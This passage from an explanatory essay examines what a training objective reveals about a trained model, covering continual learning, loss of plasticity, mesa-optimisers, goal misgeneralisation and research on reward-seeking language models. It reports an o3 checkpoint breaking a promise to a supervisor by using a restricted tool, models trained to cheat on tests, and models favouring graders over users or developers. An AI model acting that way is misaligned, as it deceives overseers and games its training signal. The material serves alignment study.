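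The two repairs suit different questions. Predicting what another 1,000 steps will do to a checkpoint requires the current stage's objective, data and optimiser state. If the question is why a released model gives short answers when length appears in no loss term, the explanation has to include the developers' choices.

### Learning that never finishes

Both repairs assume that training ends with a finished model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe problems in which the best agents never stop searching among a set of basic behaviours. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to reconsider the assumption that learning means finding the solution to a task, as well as the reward hypothesis and the field's focus on environments instead of agents.

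Their objection is easiest to see when the right answer keeps changing. Suppose a learner must predict a number that is 0 for 100 steps, then 1 for 100 steps, and so on. The best fixed hypothesis is to predict 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per step. Gradient descent with step size 0.5 halves its distance from the current number at every step. After each switch its squared errors are about 1, ¼, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 4/3, or about 0.013 per step. This is almost 20 times smaller than the error of the best fixed hypothesis. If the step size shrank towards zero, as many convergence proofs require, gradient descent would lose this advantage.

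Enlarging the hypothesis space can bring back a final solution. The rule "predict the last number seen" is a fixed function from histories to predictions, and its squared error is only 0.01. The definition of continual learning similarly depends on the set of basic behaviours. An agent that alternates forever between two behaviours never settles if the set contains only those two, but if the set also contains the alternating rule, the agent settled on it at the start. Whether learning finishes therefore depends partly on what we count as a hypothesis, though a fixed rule that covers every future change may be far too large to find or store.

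Ordinary networks can lose the ability to learn, which matters for a learner that has to keep adapting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. This differs from forgetting because accuracy was measured on each new task, not on earlier ones.

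The two-parameter ReLU network can lose its plasticity in one step. Suppose it starts at w = 1 and v = 2, with a single training input of 1 and a target of −4. The output is 2, so the residual is −6. With a step size of 0.1, w falls by 1.2 to −0.2 and v falls by 0.6 to 1.4. The hidden unit now outputs 0 for every positive input, so the slopes of the loss in w and v are both zero. If the next task has a target of 3, this network's output stays at 0, while a fresh network at (1, 2) reaches 2.52 after one step. Both networks have the same objective and can express the same functions.

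Dohare and colleagues found that as training went on, more of these dead units appeared, weights grew and internal features became less varied. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. These resets don't follow the gradient of the loss, and they would be pointless if no further tasks followed. Pascanu and colleagues found that networks trained with the Shampoo optimiser forgot less in their tests. They argue that such an optimiser could also help here, because it overshoots less than gradient descent and leaves more directions free for new learning.

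It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. Six stages are far fewer than 2,000 tasks, and Olmo 3 was still improving when its extended reinforcement learning stopped for lack of computing power. Its continued improvement is weak evidence against a serious loss of plasticity in that run, but doesn't show what would happen over many more rounds of training.

A defender of the three-part description can reply that most people use a frozen snapshot of a model, so there is a final hypothesis to study. This was still true of open models in autumn 2026. Instella-MoE and Apertus 1.5 are fixed, downloadable files, and further training of Olmo 3 appeared as a separate version. The main closed models also come in numbered versions, but outsiders can't check whether their weights change between releases.

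One exception is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In September 2025 it described training its code-completion model on whether users accept the suggestions, and releasing new versions several times a day. A test of that model applies to only one version, which may be out of use by the next day.

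## What the training objective says about the trained model

Once the weights are fixed, the objective has no further influence on what the model does. A spam filter trained on the log loss doesn't compute the log loss when it sorts a new email. People often infer that a model will pursue the objective from the fact that training selected it for scoring well on that objective. This conclusion is sometimes right, but it doesn't follow from the objective alone.

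### Optimised for a goal, or optimising for one

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. In their example, a bottle cap is optimised for holding water because a designer searched through possible objects for one that keeps water in a bottle. The cap isn't optimising for anything, since it runs no search. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent and planning programs meet this definition, but image classifiers generally don't. Whether a network meets it depends on the algorithm its weights implement, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

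Training can produce a network that does run such a search. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and distinguish three objectives:

- The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose among models, such as a loss or an expected return.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimiser uses to choose among its own outputs. A network that runs no search has none.
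- The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is what a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to a reward, would recover.

Every system has a behavioural objective, but it can be trivial. For a bottle cap, it may be "1 for whatever the cap does, and 0 otherwise", and any learner can be given an objective of this form.

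Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap between the training objective and the trained agent's own objective with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the trained agent might go to the door or to a red object. It would navigate skilfully either way. If it goes to a red object, its ability has generalised but its objective hasn't, and they call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

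They use these terms to divide alignment into two problems. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the designers want and the base objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. If the designers wanted the agent to leave the building, an agent that keeps walking into cupboards shows an outer alignment failure, because the reward counts cupboard doors. An agent that walks to a red fire extinguisher shows an inner alignment failure.

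### The inference, premise by premise

The maze is one case of a general argument:

1. Training found a hypothesis that scores well on the training data.
2. Many hypotheses score equally well on those data.
3. Those hypotheses behave differently on other inputs.
4. The objective alone therefore can't tell us which of them training found.

For large networks, the second and third premises are hard to dispute, since even one equation with two unknowns has a line of zero-loss solutions that disagree about new inputs. The argument concludes only that showing what the model pursues takes more information, and the model may still pursue L.

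This kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, has been observed in experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A similar error had appeared earlier in a pneumonia classifier, which learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. The training score could not have revealed either error. Finding them required testing the models on inputs where the intended and accidental rules give different outputs.

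More varied data make the objective more informative. If 1% of the training mazes have a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the door rule has an average reward of 1 and the red rule 0.99. The door rule now scores higher, but only slightly, and a small batch will usually contain no maze that separates the two rules. More variety also can't separate rules that agree throughout the training data. For example, "do whatever earns reward here" agrees with the door rule in every maze where the reward is correct.

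When the training data don't separate the candidates, the choice depends on the optimisation procedure and the model it starts from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for example, predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden drops while a measure of complexity rose. The proof concerns an idealised probability distribution over policies, so the evidence that the theory extends to gradient descent is that experiment. If the theory holds for the maze, and recognising red is simpler than recognising doors, training on red doors would produce the red rule, because the more complex rule wouldn't reduce regret any further.

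The starting model may matter even more for language models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the internal features of several models during reinforcement learning. The changes were small and gradual, mostly in late-layer features that deal with formatting, and directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the gain from training. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly elicits what the starting model already had. If so, an explanation of such a model's behaviour should start with its earlier training, which had different objectives, and then consider the reward.

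The trained model also depends on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with GRPO and let it set its own reward, a number from 0 to 9, after each answer. The 60 runs started from the same weights and were split evenly between two wordings of the request for a number. They ended up with very different characters. Some claimed human-like feelings, others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and others praised their own drafts as worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the objective changes with the model, so any answer is optimal if the model has come to rate it 9. When an objective leaves this much open, the outcome depends largely on the random seed.

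### Reward as a signal

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people misunderstand what reward does. Reward multiplies policy-gradient updates, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation needn't refer to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that is rewarded for picking up litter and might acquire the rule "if the litter detector fires near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine". Training strengthened that rule because it led to reward, but the rule refers only to litter. Betley would like researchers to describe language models as collections of computations that gain or lose influence during training.

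Turner's argument refutes the claim that a model trained on reward must pursue reward, but it doesn't show that no model will. "Work out what will be graded, and do that" is also a computation, and training strengthens it whenever it leads to higher reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. They reserve the word "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader (the process that scores their outputs) and act on beliefs about it, so whether a particular model is reward-seeking has to be measured.

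In another essay from 2022, Turner opposed splitting alignment into an outer problem, writing an objective that stays correct however hard a system optimises it, and an inner problem, making the model adopt exactly that objective. Turner considers both extremely hard and neither necessary, because a loss function is a tool for shaping a model and needn't express the goal. In the maze example, designers who want an agent that seeks doors of every colour could train it in mazes where only the doors are red and reward it for reaching anything red. That objective is wrong, but the agent could still learn to seek doors of every colour, in which case the outer gap between the designers' goal and the objective would be cancelled by the inner gap between the objective and what the agent learned.

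So designers don't have to close both gaps separately. But they can't rely on the gaps cancelling unless they can predict which rule a given objective and dataset will produce, and at present they mostly can't. The split is still useful, though more for diagnosing failures than for planning how to build a model. For example, the agent that walks into cupboards needs a different reward, while the one that walks to the fire extinguisher needs different training mazes.

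### Doubts about an inner search

A network has a mesa-objective only if it contains a search with an explicit objective, and it may not contain one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Later work has not settled the question. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks with no built-in planner to forage in a simulated world. The agents explored systematically, remembered patches of food and showed what the researchers call implicit planning of future moves. The researchers could detect this planning only with analysis methods borrowed from neuroscience. An agent's behaviour can therefore look planned even when nobody has found a list of options, or a score for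 ranking them, in its network.

Some capable agents can be proved to contain a model of their environment, but not to have a goal. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that see the full state of their environment and never act at random. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state, P(s′ | s, a). A 1970 result was meant to show something similar, but its definition of a model was so loose that always taking the same action could qualify. Knowing what actions lead to is different from preferring some outcomes to others, and the theorem can't identify a preference in any case, because it applies to agents that can serve many different goals.

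Much of the worry about mesa-optimisation applies even if the trained model does not perform a search. The agent that runs to the right may follow a few reflexes and have no mesa-objective, but it still misses the coin. An outsider can test whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about reward change, regardless of the algorithm that connects the two.

### Whose preferences the model follows

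Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, built a test to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what the grader rewards. In training, the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team changed the models' beliefs about what graders reward and what users prefer. It fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which graders reward one way of writing code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between how the two copies write code shows whether the model follows the graders' preference or the users'.

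The design needs two parties with conflicting preferences. The team first tried documents about a single party, using models it had deliberately trained to please one known party, and the method failed to identify that party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. When the documents gave two parties opposed preferences, the party that the model had been trained to please always had the largest gap on short programming tasks.

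The team then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run, while the gaps between other parties stayed comparatively flat. In another test, on honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise. The last column, calculated from those shares, compares the odds of breaking it under the two beliefs.

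| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so the 9% rate is the striking result. Believing that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make the model behave honestly, against the leadership's stated wishes. A developer who saw only that behaviour could easily mistake it for a commitment to honesty.

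Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In an open model, gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned a weaker tendency to cheat shifted far less. Højmark and colleagues point out that cheating is still different from reward-seeking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

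The early and late checkpoints come from the same run, so the reward that training maximised can't explain the difference between them. In the three-part description, each checkpoint has a score, but two checkpoints can reach their scores by responding to different things. The experiment adds a way to find out what each one responds to, by changing one belief and observing the effect.

The results mostly concern coding, the trend varies between evaluations, and the documents may differ in some other way that favours the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. This was a course project on one family of models, and Højmark and colleagues report that instilled beliefs don't always surface during a task. The null result could therefore mean that Olmo 3 isn't reward-seeking,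 or that it didn't use the beliefs the documents were meant to instil. It still counts against assuming that any amount of reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Even a large gap does not establish the model's motive, because the measure counts both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

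### Which traits spread during training

Measurements on checkpoints show that a trait became more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

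The basic reason why an objective can't settle the matter takes one line. Let τ be the share of a model's responses that have some trait. A small step of gradient ascent on the expected return J changes τ by about

η ∇τ · ∇J

which is the step size times the products of the two slopes, summed over all parameters. A trait can spread without earning any reward itself, provided the weight changes that raise J also raise τ. The objective determines J, but the slopes of τ depend on the network and its present weights.

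Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A small model shows why variety could matter. Developers train a system on N kinds of task, equally often. At the start, it solves each kind with a rule specific to that task 20% of the time, and with a general rule, "work out what the grader checks", 2% of the time. Both rules always succeed and everything else fails, so the objective scores them equally. Each option has an adjustable score, its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, and all the tasks share the general rule's score. The first update raises a specific rule's score in proportion to 0.2/N, since only one episode in N involves its task. It raises the general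 rule's score in proportion to 0.02. The general rule therefore grows faster if N is above 10. With very small steps, the shares once failures have fallen to 1% are:

| Kinds of task | Task-specific rule | General rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With one kind of task, a lead of ten to one grows to about 170 to one, although both rules earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and uses them to argue for studying how aligned a model is before heavy reinforcement learning. If the general rule started at 0.2% instead of 2%, it would need more than 100 kinds of task to overtake. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its own toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to win, and the boundary between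 winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

These toy models assume that guessing what the grader wants works as well as solving the task directly. A real model that often guessed wrong would lose reward, so the task-specific rules would keep their advantage for longer. The assumption becomes more realistic as models get better at recognising how they are graded.

Designers can penalise the rule "go to red" by adding blue doors to the training mazes, but adding more kinds of task can strengthen the rule "find out what the grader wants". That rule and the intended one lead to different behaviour only when the grader's judgement differs from the designers' intention, and in those cases training rewards the model for following the grader.
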